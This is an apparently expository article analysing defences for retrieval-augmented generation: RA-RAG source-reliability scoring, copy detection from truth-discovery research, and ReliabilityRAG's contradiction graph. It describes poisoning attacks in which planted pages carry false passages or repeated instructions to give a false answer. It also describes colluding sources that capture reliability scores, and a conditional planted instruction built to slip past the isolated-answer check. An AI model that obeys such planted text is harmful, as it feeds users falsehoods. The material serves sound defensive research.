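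No proof covers RA-RAG in this situation. Li and Yu proved a limit on the error rate for a shortened version of their method, with two labels, every worker labelling every item, and only one round of reweighting. The proof requires the workers' average accuracy to be well above one half. By their formula, nine workers need an average of about 80%, and 31 workers need about 64%. Nine sources, seven of them mostly false, fall far short of that. Li and Yu also warn that the full loop can get stuck on a wrong solution.

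### How much would known reliabilities help?

Estimated weights can be tested against an ideal vote, in which every voter's reliability is known in advance. Li and Yu ran this comparison on simulated workers, with three possible labels and 31 workers who each labelled about 30% of the 200 items. When the average worker was barely better than guessing, the ideal vote did better than the loop. As the average rose, the loop's error rate quickly approached that of the ideal vote. More items also helped the loop, because each worker's record became longer, but they didn't help the ideal vote, because it already used the true reliabilities.

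With RA-RAG's nine sources, weighting cannot make up for missing coverage. The two mostly right sources each have documents on 60% of the questions. If their coverage is independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the questions have no documents from either. The only available answers to those questions come from mostly false sources, so even if the system knew each source's reliability perfectly, it could do little more than decline to answer. With eight mostly right sources, such questions almost never arise.

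This accounts for a large part of RA-RAG's decline. Missing coverage alone would have lowered accuracy from 0.737 to roughly 0.62, but the measured value is 0.558. So about two thirds of the loss comes from good sources having no answer, and the remaining third comes from other causes, including imperfect weights and votes that the good sources lost. The estimate is rough, since a mostly false source is occasionally right, but it suggests that in this test a better way of estimating reliability would have raised accuracy less than adding one more good source.

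With only one bad source, both methods still miss about 26% of the questions. Nearly every source is good in this case, so the weights can't be the main problem. It is more likely that the retriever picked the wrong text, the small model misread it, or the scoring marked a correct answer wrong because of its wording.

### What the filter contributes

Hwang and colleagues also tested RA-RAG without the filter for unsupported answers. They used TriviaQA with five sources, four of them mostly false and one mostly right. Accuracy was 0.537 with the filter and 0.490 without it.

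The filter is especially valuable in this set-up because the single good source has no information on about 40% of the questions. On those questions, the model may invent an answer and attribute it to the most trusted source. A system with many good sources would probably lose less by dropping the filter, because other reliable answers would outvote the invented one. Newer models may also be better at reporting that the documents don't contain an answer, which would make the filter less useful.

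### The cost of asking every source

RA-RAG calls its answering model once for every source it consults, whereas an ordinary RAG system calls it once per question, so RA-RAG's computation grows with the number of sources. In a test with 1,000 sources, Hwang and colleagues found that consulting only the most reliable relevant ones cut the number of tokens the model processed by 99.1%. Accuracy fell from 0.780 to 0.768, or about 17 fewer correct answers on 1,400 questions.

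The reduction in tokens is about what one would expect. If each source takes about the same number of tokens to read, the remaining 0.9% is enough for roughly nine sources out of 1,000. At 60% coverage, finding five relevant sources takes a little over eight attempts on average.

In a pool of 1,000 sources, the few with the highest scores will all score nearly the same, so their votes count almost equally. The scores therefore matter mainly for choosing which sources vote. Selection also prevents the combined weight of many bad sources from matching that of a good one, which could otherwise happen in a large pool. But a specialised source with a middling overall score may never be selected, even for questions on the subject it covers best.

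Li and Yu saw the effects of such specialisation among human workers. In one of their data sets, 17 people judged whether the smiles in 159 photographs were genuine. Some workers were good at one group of photographs and bad at the rest, and others were the reverse. The more elaborate method descended from Dawid and Skene did worse on these data than counting every worker's vote equally. Li and Yu's simpler loop did better than both, and was more than 100 times faster than the strongest rival method. So a single score per source can still work when sources are somewhat uneven across subjects, but it doesn't show which source to ask about which subject.

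The selection step saves no time during estimation, because every source has to answer every test question. With 1,000 sources and 200 questions, estimation took 14.8 hours to produce 200,000 isolated answers, or about a quarter of a second each. The operator can store these answers, so adding one source later would require only 200 more answers and a new round of voting. Fifteen hours isn't much of a burden for a library that changes once a year, but news sites change by the hour, so their pages will have changed somewhat by the time the scores are ready.

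### Newer models and later systems

The models in these tests are more than two years old, and no one appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. A better model would probably make every method more accurate, but it would not change how votes add up, so RA-RAG should keep its advantage over equal voting when most sources are bad. It is less clear whether RA-RAG would still beat giving a strong model all the documents at once. Schuster and colleagues found a strong effect of repetition, which is some reason to think it would.

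Later systems have moved away from two of RA-RAG's choices. The first is estimating source reliability only once, in advance. A source that is accurate during the test but later publishes falsehoods keeps its weight until someone reruns the estimation. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that adjusts the scores after each question. It draws a few sources at random, favouring those that have been useful before, and ranks the documents they return. After answering from the highest-ranked documents, it scores them sentence by sentence and updates the usefulness and reliability scores of their sources.

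This spreads the work of estimation over normal use and lets a source's rating fall soon after its quality does. However, the system updates a source's rating only when one of its documents reaches the final set. A source with a poor early record comes up less often, so its rating has fewer chances to recover even if the source has improved. RA-RAG, by contrast, treats all sources alike in its test batch.

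RA-RAG's other choice is to give each source a single score and seek a complete answer from each one. Suppose a user asks where the director of a certain film was born. One source names the director and another contains her biography. Neither has the full answer, so RA-RAG records "I don't know" for both. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses such questions by scoring individual statements. (Shen and colleagues' ReliabilityRAG is a different system.) A language model breaks each document into three-part statements, such as "film, directed by, person", and rates the credibility of each one in advance. When a user asks a question, the system combines each statement's credibility with its relevance and keeps the highest-scoring statements. It then links them into chains, for example from the film to its director to her birthplace.

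Jiang and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on three sets of such questions, to which they had added falsehoods. Scoring each statement can catch one false sentence on an otherwise good page, which a score for the whole source will miss. But their method has a language model rate each statement, whereas RA-RAG uses the source's record of agreement with other sources. The model may have little information about a small company or a recent event, in which case a source's long record of accuracy on other questions could be the better guide.

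## Where RA-RAG's scores go wrong: real speakers and shared falsehoods

A long record is a good guide only if the score is accurate. Besides their artificial sources, Hwang and colleagues scored three real speakers: two politicians and a breaking-news account on X.

### Two politicians and a news account

For the politicians, Hwang and colleagues took claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had judged and treated its verdicts as correct. For the X account, they collected posts from 1 to 13 January 2025 and checked them by hand against fact-checking sites.

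They then turned each claim into a question ("Is it true that ...?"), fetched the top 20 Google News results and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer the question from those results. Speakers implicitly answer "yes" to all their own claims, so a speaker's score is in effect the share of their claims that the news results confirm. The table's last column gives the share of claims on which the system's verdict matched the fact-checkers'.

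| Speaker | True claims | False claims | True reliability | Estimated reliability | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 64 | 324 | 0.165 | 0.175 | 0.949 |
| Politician B | 63 | 41 | 0.606 | 0.539 | 0.932 |
| X account | 180 | 64 | 0.738 | 0.660 | 0.795 |

The system ranked the three speakers correctly, and no estimate is off by more than 0.08. Politician A's estimate is closer because most of the errors cancelled out. An accuracy of 0.949 means about 20 wrong verdicts, but the estimate is only four claims too high, so the system must have accepted about 12 false claims and rejected about 8 true ones. For Politician B, the system made seven wrong verdicts and the estimate is seven claims too low, so it rejected seven true claims and accepted no false ones.

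The politicians may also have been unusually easy to score, because a news search for a claim that PolitiFact has judged can return PolitiFact's own article, in which case the system is partly looking up the answer. Fact-checkers also choose claims that need checking. Politician A's 0.165 is the share of true claims among those, so it probably understates how often the same person's ordinary statements are true.

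Hwang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on the X account to a lack of other sources to confirm recent posts. Their published numbers allow a closer look at what went wrong and at a much stronger result they report for the same account.

### What a correlation of 0.991 shows

Three speakers give only three points of comparison, so Hwang and colleagues resampled each speaker's claims to make versions in which the share of true claims ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. For the X account, the correlation between estimated and true reliability was 0.991, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. They conclude that the estimates closely match the true values.

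The correlation can't establish that. Suppose the system confirms a share *a* of true claims and a share *b* of false ones. A source whose true share is *p* then has an expected score of

a·p + b·(1 − p) = b + (a − b)·p.

This is a straight line in *p*. Resampling changes *p* but reuses the same posts, so *a* and *b* stay about the same and the points fall near the line whatever its slope. In a perfect system, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, every score would equal the true share. A poor system with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4 would give the same sources scores between 0.42 and 0.58, but with enough posts its correlation would also be close to 1.

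Hwang and colleagues do not report *a* and *b*, but the table's figures for the X account determine them if every post got a "yes" or a "no":

- 0.738a + 0.262b = 0.660 (the estimated reliability)
- 0.738a + 0.262(1 − b) = 0.795 (the accuracy)

Solving gives a ≈ 0.81 and b ≈ 0.24, so the system rejected about 35 of the 180 true posts and accepted about 16 of the 64 false ones. (No whole numbers fit exactly, perhaps because a post or two got no answer.) The expected score is therefore about 0.24 + 0.57p. A version of the account that is right 10% of the time would score about 0.30, and one that is right 90% of the time would score about 0.75. The score would be correct only for a version that is right about 56% of the time.

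The resampled versions' average accuracy, 0.801, provides a check on this calculation. If their true shares were spread evenly around one half, the average accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, so the slope, a − b, is about 0.60, which is close to 0.57 and far from 1. The correlation of 0.991 is therefore good evidence that the method ranks versions of one account correctly, but little evidence that the scores themselves are right.

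RA-RAG's selection step needs only the order of the scores, since it consults the most reliable sources first, but the vote also uses their size. With nine sources, RA-RAG's formula would give a weight of 7.1 to a source that is right 90% of the time and −0.1 to one that is right 10% of the time. With the compressed scores, the weights would be 5.8 and 1.7, so four of the bad sources could outvote the good one if they gave the same answer.

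The scores can even rank sources of different kinds in the wrong order. The same calculation gives *a* ≈ 0.88 and *b* ≈ 0.04 for Politician A, and *a* ≈ 0.89 and *b* close to zero for Politician B. The system was therefore only somewhat worse at confirming the X account's true posts. The larger difference was that it also confirmed a quarter of the account's false posts. A likely reason is that news sites repeat a new rumour before anyone has refuted it. As a result, a breaking-news account that is right 10% of the time would score 0.30, slightly more than a speaker like Politician A who is right 30% of the time.

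This experiment tested only the scores. It did not use them to answer questions from real sources, so it doesn't measure how much such errors would reduce accuracy.

### Why the benchmark's falsehoods were easy to outvote

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so any two sources that get it wrong agree with each other. The main benchmark is much easier for voting, because a source that gives a false answer picks it at random from nine.

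Take the hardest setting, with seven mostly false sources out of nine. Suppose that those seven are right 10% of the time, that the other two are right 90% of the time, and that each source covers 60% of the questions. On an average question, the correct answer gets

0.6 × (2 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1) = 1.5 votes.

The wrong answers get 3.9 votes in total, spread over nine answers, so each gets about 0.43. The correct answer has more than three times the support of any one wrong answer, even though most of the votes are wrong.

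The correct answer can still lose on individual questions if the most popular wrong answer gets more votes. When four wrong votes fall at random on nine answers, at least two land on the same answer 54% of the time. But over 200 test questions, the good sources win often enough for the loop to identify them.

A source that is right 10% of the time and otherwise picks among nine wrong answers is guessing at random, since it gives each of the ten possible answers equally often. Its votes add noise without favoring one falsehood the way a propaganda site or a popular myth would. If the seven false sources all gave the same wrong answer whenever they were wrong, that answer would get about 3.8 votes and the correct answer would still get 1.5.

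Falsehoods do spread this way in practice. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines.

### How a shared falsehood captures the scores

An invented example shows how the loop handles such agreement. Five sources answer the same ten test questions. Two are always right and three are always wrong.

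If the three give different wrong answers, the correct answer wins the first vote on every question by 2 to 1 to 1 to 1. The two honest sources get a score of 1 and the others get 0. With five sources, these scores become weights of 4 and −1, and the next vote leaves these weights unchanged.

If the three sources repeat the same falsehood on every question, they win every first-round vote 3 to 2. Each then gets a score of 1 and a weight of 4, while the two honest sources each get a score of 0 and a weight of −1. In the second vote, the falsehood has a total weight of 12 and the truth has −2. The scores therefore stay the same, and further rounds can't change the result.

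The three need not agree on everything. If they share a falsehood on up to four of the ten questions and scatter their errors on the rest, the loop recovers: the pair's wins on the other questions give them enough weight to win back the shared ones. At five shared questions it stops halfway, with all five sources at 0.5. With seven or more, the honest pair end at zero. (With six, the result depends on how the system breaks ties.)

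The harm also extends beyond the questions on which the three agreed. On a later question, each of them has a weight of 4 even if they now contradict one another, while the honest pair's joint support counts as −2. An attacker who controlled several sources would only need them to agree during the estimation phase. (Planted pages that agree on the user's own question are a separate problem, since they can win a vote without having touched the scores.)

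### Detecting copies

The most obvious reason for sources to share a falsehood is copying, which truth discovery researchers studied long before RA-RAG. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presented a way to detect copying using only the sources' answers. Independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake, so a shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer.

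Let ε be the chance that a source is wrong when it answers for itself, *n* the number of possible wrong answers, and *c* the share of a copier's answers that it takes from the other source. Two independent sources make the same mistake with probability ε²/n. If one copies from the other, the probability is cε + (1 − c)ε²/n. The table uses ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, the values Dong and colleagues used for data from online bookshops.

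| Two sources' answers on one item | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | × 1.2 |
| Same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | × 400 |
| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | ÷ 5 |

Suppose two sources agree on twelve items and differ on three, and the prior odds of copying are 1 to 4. The probability of copying is then about 2% if all twelve shared answers are true, but above 99.9% if two of them are false.

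The strength of this evidence depends on how many wrong answers are possible. A shared mistake multiplies the odds by 36 when there are nine possible wrong answers, as in RA-RAG's benchmark, but by only 8 when there are two. The method assumes more than one possible wrong answer, so it does not cover yes/no questions.

Dong and colleagues then discount the votes of likely copiers. If three sources give the same answer and two of them are almost certainly copiers, the three votes count as about 1, 0.2 and 0.04, or 1.24 in total. Copiers keep some weight because they may have checked the answer or found it independently.

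However, the system has to know which answers are true to tell which shared answers are mistakes, so this method also alternates between estimating which sources copy and estimating which answers are true. Dong and colleagues stress that it must allow for copying from the first vote. Otherwise, a source with many copies wins that vote, its errors are accepted as true, and the copies seem to share only correct answers. An operator who ran RA-RAG's loop unchanged and looked for copying afterwards would have the same problem.

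In the paper's example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Three of the sources, an original and two imperfect copies, outvote the other two and produce the wrong employer for three researchers. At first the method also gives the two better sources a high probability of copying, because they agree on three of the five employers. But they agree less than the other three sources do, so the method reduces their votes less. On where Alon Halevy works, the correct answer wins by 1.30 to 1.24. The method then treats all the answers shared by the better pair as true, and its estimate of the probability that one copied the other falls from 0.87 to 0.18. With accuracy weights added, it gets all five employers right.

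That thin margin would disappear in the invented ten-question example, where the two honest sources agree on everything and so look as much like copies as the three liars do. Their combined votes would shrink to about 1.2, and the falsehood would win with 1.24. The method relies on honest sources differing somewhere, as most real ones do, through gaps or small mistakes of their own.

### How well copy detection works

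Dong and colleagues tested several methods on author lists from 877 online bookshops, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. Plain voting got 71% of the lists right. Weighting shops by accuracy while ignoring copying, which is RA-RAG's general approach, raised this to 79%. Discounting copies without weighting shops gave 83%, and doing both gave 87%. A vote among only the ten most-copied shops got 58%, so being copied often was not a sign of accuracy.

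In simulations with 25 to 100 sources, 80% of them copiers, weighting sources by estimated accuracy did worse than a plain vote unless the method also checked for copying. As with the ten questions, when enough sources copy an error, they all look accurate, and the weights then give the error more influence. The weights helped on the bookshop data, so the harm depends on how much copying there is and whether it spreads errors. People choosing sources for a RAG system probably won't know either in advance.

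Copy detection also helps less when most independent sources are poor. Another simulation had ten independent sources and nine copiers of one of them. When the independent sources were wrong 90% of the time, the combined method detected the copying, but the independent sources' answers were so scattered that a falsehood could win even after being heavily discounted, and the copiers gradually came to dominate the scores. In RA-RAG's hardest setting, most sources are about that inaccurate.

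Deliberate liars can also hide. Dong and colleagues added groups of falsifiers to 25 ordinary sources. When the falsifiers copied one another on every item, even 1,000 of them could not change a single answer. When they copied a source that was correct on everything except the target, and filled in a fifth of their answers at random, four were enough to change that answer. Changing five answers at once took more than 700 of them, because each extra shared lie is more evidence against them. The defence is therefore much stronger against lies about many subjects than against a lie about one.

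RA-RAG already collects most of what copy detection needs. If two sources each cover 60% of 200 test questions independently, they have about 72 questions in common, but two real websites may have far fewer. In the bookshop data, the average shop listed only 28 books, and only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of shops had ten or more books in common. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since the full method took about three minutes on that data.

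### Errors in common without copying

Sources can make the same mistakes without copying one another. Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues (2014), in *Fusing Data with Correlations*, studied programs that extract facts from web pages. Four of five such programs extracted the false statement that Barack Obama was "administered by" John G. Roberts, the Chief Justice, from Obama's Wikipedia page. Three of the four used similar rules to read the text. A calculation that treated the programs as independent gave the statement a 62% chance of being correct, while one that allowed for the correlation gave it 37%.

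RA-RAG has a similar weakness, because the same answering model reads every source's documents. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of sentence, it will attribute the same wrong answer to several careful sources, and the vote will count these answers as independent confirmation. Copy detection could then mistake the careful sources for copiers.

Pochampally and colleagues measure how often each group of sources gives the same true statements and how often it gives the same false ones. Suppose three sources each list 60% of the true statements on a subject and 20% of the false ones, and all three list a certain statement. What this does to the odds that the statement is true depends on how the sources are related:

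- If they are independent, it multiplies the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- If they are identical copies, it multiplies them by 3.
- If they overlap on true statements but make their errors independently, it multiplies them by 0.6 / 0.2³ = 75.
- If they find true statements independently but overlap on false ones, it multiplies them by 0.6³ / 0.2 = 1.08, so their agreement is worth almost nothing.

A method that looks only for copying would wrongly discount the sources in the third case. This happened in the bookshop data. Pochampally and colleagues found that 97% of the statements the copy-detection method accepted were true, but it accepted only 82% of the true statements, partly because it had also discounted votes for true statements.

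Sources that agree on true entries are often not the same ones that agree on false entries. Among the bookshops, grouping sources by each kind of agreement produced groups with very different members. In a separate set of restaurant listings, six of the seven sources, which included Yelp and Foursquare, were strongly correlated on false entries. There were only 25 false entries, so the exact grouping is uncertain, but agreement among six well-known sites that share errors is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent ones.

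Pochampally and colleagues' more general method computes the correlations from statements that people have already marked true or false, whereas RA-RAG's main attraction is that it needs no such marking. The full calculation also needs two numbers for every possible group of sources, which means 1,022 numbers for nine sources and more than two billion for thirty. Approximations need fewer, and one that corrected only for the smaller groups came close to the exact result on the data sets Pochampally and colleagues used.

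Even a few test questions with known answers could help RA-RAG. In the invented case, scoring the sources only on one such question would separate the honest pair from the other three. Outside ratings could also help. If each honest source started with slightly more than one and a half times the weight of each of the others, the pair would win the first vote, and the loop would then confirm their higher weights. Ratings of news outlets like those Ge and colleagues used have many gaps, but an outlet's rating does not rise automatically when other sites copy its errors.

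### Specialist subjects, old scores and hacked accounts

Hwang and colleagues say their method is limited on specialist subjects, where there are few other sources to check against, and they suggest bringing in expert knowledge. The voting rule can fail on these subjects when only two sources cover a question and they disagree, because the first vote is a tie. It can also fail when only one source covers a question, because that source's answer wins automatically and earns it a point. A site on a subject that nobody else writes about can therefore get a perfect score without any other source confirming its answers. In a nine-source benchmark with 60% coverage, a source is almost never the only one covering a question, but a specialist site often would be.

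RA-RAG also lowers a specialist source's score when it correctly disagrees with the other sources. If ten general health sites repeat a popular misconception and one research institute correctly contradicts it, the institute's score falls. This can happen even if the ten sites did not copy each other and are accurate on most other matters.

Scores also go out of date between estimations. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a hacked account that suddenly spreads large amounts of false information. They consider such cases uncommon but recommend that future systems update scores continuously.

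The harm a hacked account does depends on which other sources answer the same question. Suppose the account had a reliability of 0.9 among nine sources, which gives it a weight of 7.1. Three other sources of the same quality would outvote it by 21.3 to 7.1. If there is only one other good source and it covers 60% of the questions, no good source can counter the hacked account on the other 40%. On the 60% that both answer, their weights are about equal, so a single vote from a weak source can decide the result.

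To re-estimate the hacked account's reliability, the operator needs new test questions about recent events, because the account's earlier pages are still there and still answer the old questions correctly. But cross-checking did worst on recent claims. On the X account, about a quarter of the false posts passed.

Continuous updating has a similar lag if it weighs old and new answers equally. An account with 108 correct answers out of 120 has a score of 0.9. After twenty false posts in a row, all of them caught, its score would still be 0.77, and its weight among nine sources would fall only from 7.1 to 5.9. The score would reach 0.5 only after 96 false posts. Giving recent answers more weight would speed this up, but it would also make every score noisier, and an honest source's score could drop sharply after a few reports that other outlets had not yet confirmed.

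## ReliabilityRAG: keeping the largest set of documents that do not contradict

ReliabilityRAG checks which of the documents retrieved for the current question contradict one another, then keeps the largest group without a contradiction. If two groups are equally large, it uses search rank to choose between them. Unlike RA-RAG, it needs no record of a source's past answers. Shen and colleagues released the work in September 2025 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They describe one algorithm for lists of up to about 20 documents and another that handles longer lists by sampling documents according to rank.

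### What the attacker can do

The retriever returns k documents in order of rank. The attacker picks k′ of them and replaces their text with anything. The attacker wants the system to produce a specific output, such as a mention of the attacker's own product in Google's AI Overview. Shen and colleagues assume that k′ is much smaller than k, because otherwise no defence could work. They do not consider attacks on the search company's own machines.

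They also assume that high positions are harder to capture than low ones, because search engines have long fought people who game their rankings. ReliabilityRAG then adds a second obstacle that makes use of the first.

This argument concerns Google's ranking, but the tests used a different one. Shen and colleagues worked from the short excerpts on Google's results page, which often break off before they reach the answer. They therefore reordered the excerpts with a re-ranker, a model that scores how well each text fits the question. An attacker can probably raise this score by writing the question into the page, as Zou and colleagues did to get their planted texts retrieved. Shen and colleagues assigned the planted documents their positions, so the results show how much rank helps when attackers hold low positions, but not how hard it is to get a high one.

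### The algorithm

1. The system collects an isolated answer for each document and drops any document that yields "I don't know".
2. An NLI model compares every pair of remaining answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. Ten documents make 45 pairs.
3. The system draws a contradiction graph, with one node per document and an edge between two documents if that probability is at least 0.5.
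4. It looks for the maximum independent set, the largest group of documents with no edge between any two of them. It does this by trying every possible group. Ten documents have 1,024 groups and twenty have about a million, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds.
5. If several groups tie for largest, the system compares their highest-ranked documents, then their second-highest, and so on. The first difference settles the matter.
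6. The answering model receives the question and the text of the surviving documents, and writes the final answer.

The tie rule in step 5 heavily favours the top of the list. For example, a group of documents 1, 9 and 10 beats a group of documents 2, 3 and 4. Shen and colleagues describe the rule as one of many possible rules.

The edges record only contradictions, so documents in a group don't have to support each other. A document with an irrelevant answer can belong to any group, which is one reason to drop unhelpful documents first.

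### Two planted documents, then three

In the phone question, documents 1 and 2 yield "iPhone 14", document 3 yields "iPhone", and the planted documents 4 and 5 yield "fakePhone". If the NLI model makes no mistakes, each planted document has an edge to each genuine one. The largest group with no edges between its members is {1, 2, 3}, and the language model answers from those three documents. Counting identical answers would have produced a tie, with two each for "iPhone 14" and "fakePhone" and one for "iPhone". The graph avoids the tie because "iPhone" doesn't contradict "iPhone 14".

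In Shen and colleagues' diagram of a five-document case, the consistent sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are the same size. If document 5 is planted, the NLI model has missed its contradictions with documents 1 and 2. The method still chooses {1, 2, 3}, because document 3 ranks above document 5. If the NLI model had also missed the contradiction between documents 3 and 5, the largest set would have been {1, 2, 3, 5}, and the planted document would have reached the final prompt.

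Now suppose that documents 3, 4 and 5 are all planted and all yield "fakePhone". The planted group {3, 4, 5} is larger than the genuine group {1, 2}, so the answering model receives only planted pages. The genuine pages hold the top two positions, but this doesn't change the result because rank only breaks ties.

Weighting documents by rank could change this result. If the five documents counted for 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of rank, the genuine pair would win 9 to 6. But an attacker who captured the top two positions would win by the same margin with only two pages. Shen and colleagues mention a weighted version as future work.

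On short factual questions, the method comes close to a plain vote. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) ran ReliabilityRAG and a vote in the style of RobustRAG on the same isolated answers, treating any two answers as either matching or contradicting. The largest consistent group is then the one with the most common answer, and the two methods gave identical predictions on every question. ReliabilityRAG's advantages over RobustRAG must therefore come mostly from tolerating vaguer or fuller versions of an answer, using rank to break ties, and passing on whole documents rather than RobustRAG's keywords.

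### The guarantee with perfect contradiction checks

Shen and colleagues prove two theorems. The simpler one, Theorem 2, assumes that the NLI model never errs. In that case, if k′ < k/2, the maximum independent set is exactly the set of genuine documents.

The k − k′ genuine documents do not contradict each other, so they form a group with no edges between them. Each planted document contradicts every genuine one, so a group without edges that includes a planted document cannot include any genuine ones and has at most k′ documents. Since k′ is less than half of k, the genuine group is larger.

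A "perfect" NLI model must be more than accurate here, because the proof also requires that genuine documents never contradict each other. If two genuine pages give different release dates for *Prison Break* and the model correctly reports the contradiction, its report counts as an error under the theorem.

As with RobustRAG, only useful documents count towards the majority. On average, only 26% of the documents in the RealtimeQA lists contained the correct answer word for word. At that rate, two or three documents in a list of ten would support the correct answer, and two planted documents could tie with them or win.

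### The guarantee with imperfect checks

Theorem 1 allows for errors. Let m = k − k′ be the number of genuine documents. Let ε₁ be the largest chance that the NLI model reports a contradiction between two genuine documents, and ε₂ the largest chance that it misses one between a genuine and a planted document. The theorem makes no assumption about pairs of planted documents, and the proof takes the worst case, in which they never contradict each other. The conditions are

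- k′ ≤ k/5
- ε₁ < μ/m
- ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)·e·m)

for some constants μ between 0 and 1/2 and δ between 0 and 1, with e ≈ 2.718. If they hold and k is large enough, the chance that the selected group contains no planted document is at least 1 − e^(−O(k)). In words, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the list grows. Rank plays no part in either theorem.

The proof bounds the probability of two kinds of failure. In the first, false contradictions break up the group of genuine documents. There are m(m − 1)/2 genuine pairs, so the expected number of false edges is less than μ(m − 1)/2. By a Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent events, the probability of more than μm false edges, roughly twice that number, is at most e^(−μ(m − 1)/6). Removing one document per false edge eliminates all of these edges, so a consistent group of at least (1 − μ)m genuine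 documents almost always remains.

In the other kind of failure, a group of that size contains a planted document. For this to happen, the NLI model must miss the contradiction between that document and each genuine one in the group. With s genuine documents, the chance of this is at most ε₂ to the power s. There are many possible groups, but the limit on ε₂ keeps the total probability across them small. Groups with several planted documents are even less likely, because the NLI model must miss the contradictions for each planted document separately.

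The limit on false contradictions tightens as the list grows. The table assumes that a fifth of the documents are planted and that μ is just under 1/2, which gives the loosest limit the theorem allows.

| Documents | Planted | Genuine (m) | ε₁ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.6% |

This is a problem for a theorem about large k, because an NLI model doesn't become more accurate as the list gets longer. At an error rate of 5%, eight genuine documents have about 1.4 false contradictions among them, and eighty have about 158. The limit applies to the method itself, not just to the proof. In a random graph where a fixed share of pairs are joined by edges, the largest group with no edges between its members grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. If a fifth of the documents are planted, their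 number grows in proportion to the list. With a long enough list, a planted group that never contradicts itself would therefore be larger than any consistent group of genuine documents, and the method would select it.

For ten documents, the theorem gives almost no assurance. An ε₁ of 5% is below the limit of 6.3%, but only if μ is above 0.4, and ε₂ must then be below about 17%. The proof also requires more than ten documents. Shen and colleagues give the example of at least 15 when μ is 1/4, and with three of those 15 planted, ε₁ would have to be below 2.1%.

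ReliabilityRAG therefore reports simulations for short lists. The simulations used 5,000 random contradiction graphs for each setting, with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%, and counted a failure whenever any of the largest groups contained a planted document. The failure rate stayed near zero up to about three planted documents in a list of ten, or seven in a list of twenty. Both values of ε₂ are above what Theorem 1 allows for ten documents, so the method seems to tolerate more errors than the theorem covers.

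But the proof and the simulations both assume that the NLI model's errors on different pairs are independent, which can't be true when documents give the same short answer. Suppose that six genuine documents all yield "iPhone 14", and that the NLI model has a 20% chance of missing the contradiction with a certain planted answer. If the errors were independent, the model would miss all six contradictions about once in 16,000 cases. But the six checks compare the same two pieces of text, so the model gives the same result each time and misses all six in one case out of five. An attacker who finds a wording that gets past the model for one page therefore gets past it for every page that gives the same answer.

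The theorems also assume that a planted document has the same effect whether the model reads it alone or with other documents. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write an instruction to give the correct answer if the page is the only document in the prompt and a false one otherwise. The isolated answer would then look genuine, and step 6 would put the page's full text into the final prompt. They consider this attack less practical because a harmful page must at some point diverge from the genuine ones, and the contradiction check could then detect it. That reply seems weak, because the system checks only the isolated answers. They did not test this attack. Comparing the final answer with the isolated answers could catch it.

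### Results with ten documents

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from RealtimeQA, 500 each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and 50 biography requests. In each test, they replaced one document in ten with either a false passage or an instruction to give a false answer. They repeated that text within the document (ten times for questions, three times for biographies) to make the attack stronger. GPT-4o graded the answers. It scored the biographies from 0 to 100 for accuracy, coverage and structure, using a reference text it had written from the person's Wikipedia page.

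The experiments compared ReliabilityRAG with an undefended system, with RobustRAG, and with two methods designed to handle poor or conflicting documents rather than attacks. AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows and reconcile that with the documents. InstructRAG has the model explain which documents are useful before it answers. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B with a planted instruction.

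| Method | RealtimeQA, none planted | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 | Biographies, none planted | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64 | 49 | 12 | 72.9 | 65.5 | 11.5 |
| AstuteRAG | 43 | 31 | 17 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 43.9 |
| InstructRAG | 70 | 41 | 11 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 56 | 53 | 55 | 58.6 | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 68 | 60 | 73.5 | 69.7 | 71.5 |

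With the instruction at rank 10, ReliabilityRAG answered 60% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 55% for RobustRAG and 12% with no defence. Its lead over RobustRAG is five questions out of 100 and could be due to chance, but its lead over the undefended system is far too large for that. Natural Questions gives firmer evidence because it has five times as many questions. With the instruction at the same rank, ReliabilityRAG answered 58% of them correctly, compared with 44% for RobustRAG and 13.6% with no defence.

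The method also reduced accuracy little, if at all, when there were no planted documents. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 66%, while Mistral-7B's rose from 56.2% to 60%, perhaps because dropping unhelpful documents makes a small model's task easier.

On biographies, where RobustRAG's keywords leave out much of the text, ReliabilityRAG scored about 14 points higher than RobustRAG when the attack's instruction was at rank 10. With GPT-4o-mini, the undefended system scored 9.8 under the same attack and ReliabilityRAG scored 79.

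These models are small or old, but newer ones still follow planted instructions. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reran the RealtimeQA test with Grok-4-fast. When the instruction was at rank 10, the model got 37% of questions right without a defense and 60% with ReliabilityRAG.

### When rank makes a difference

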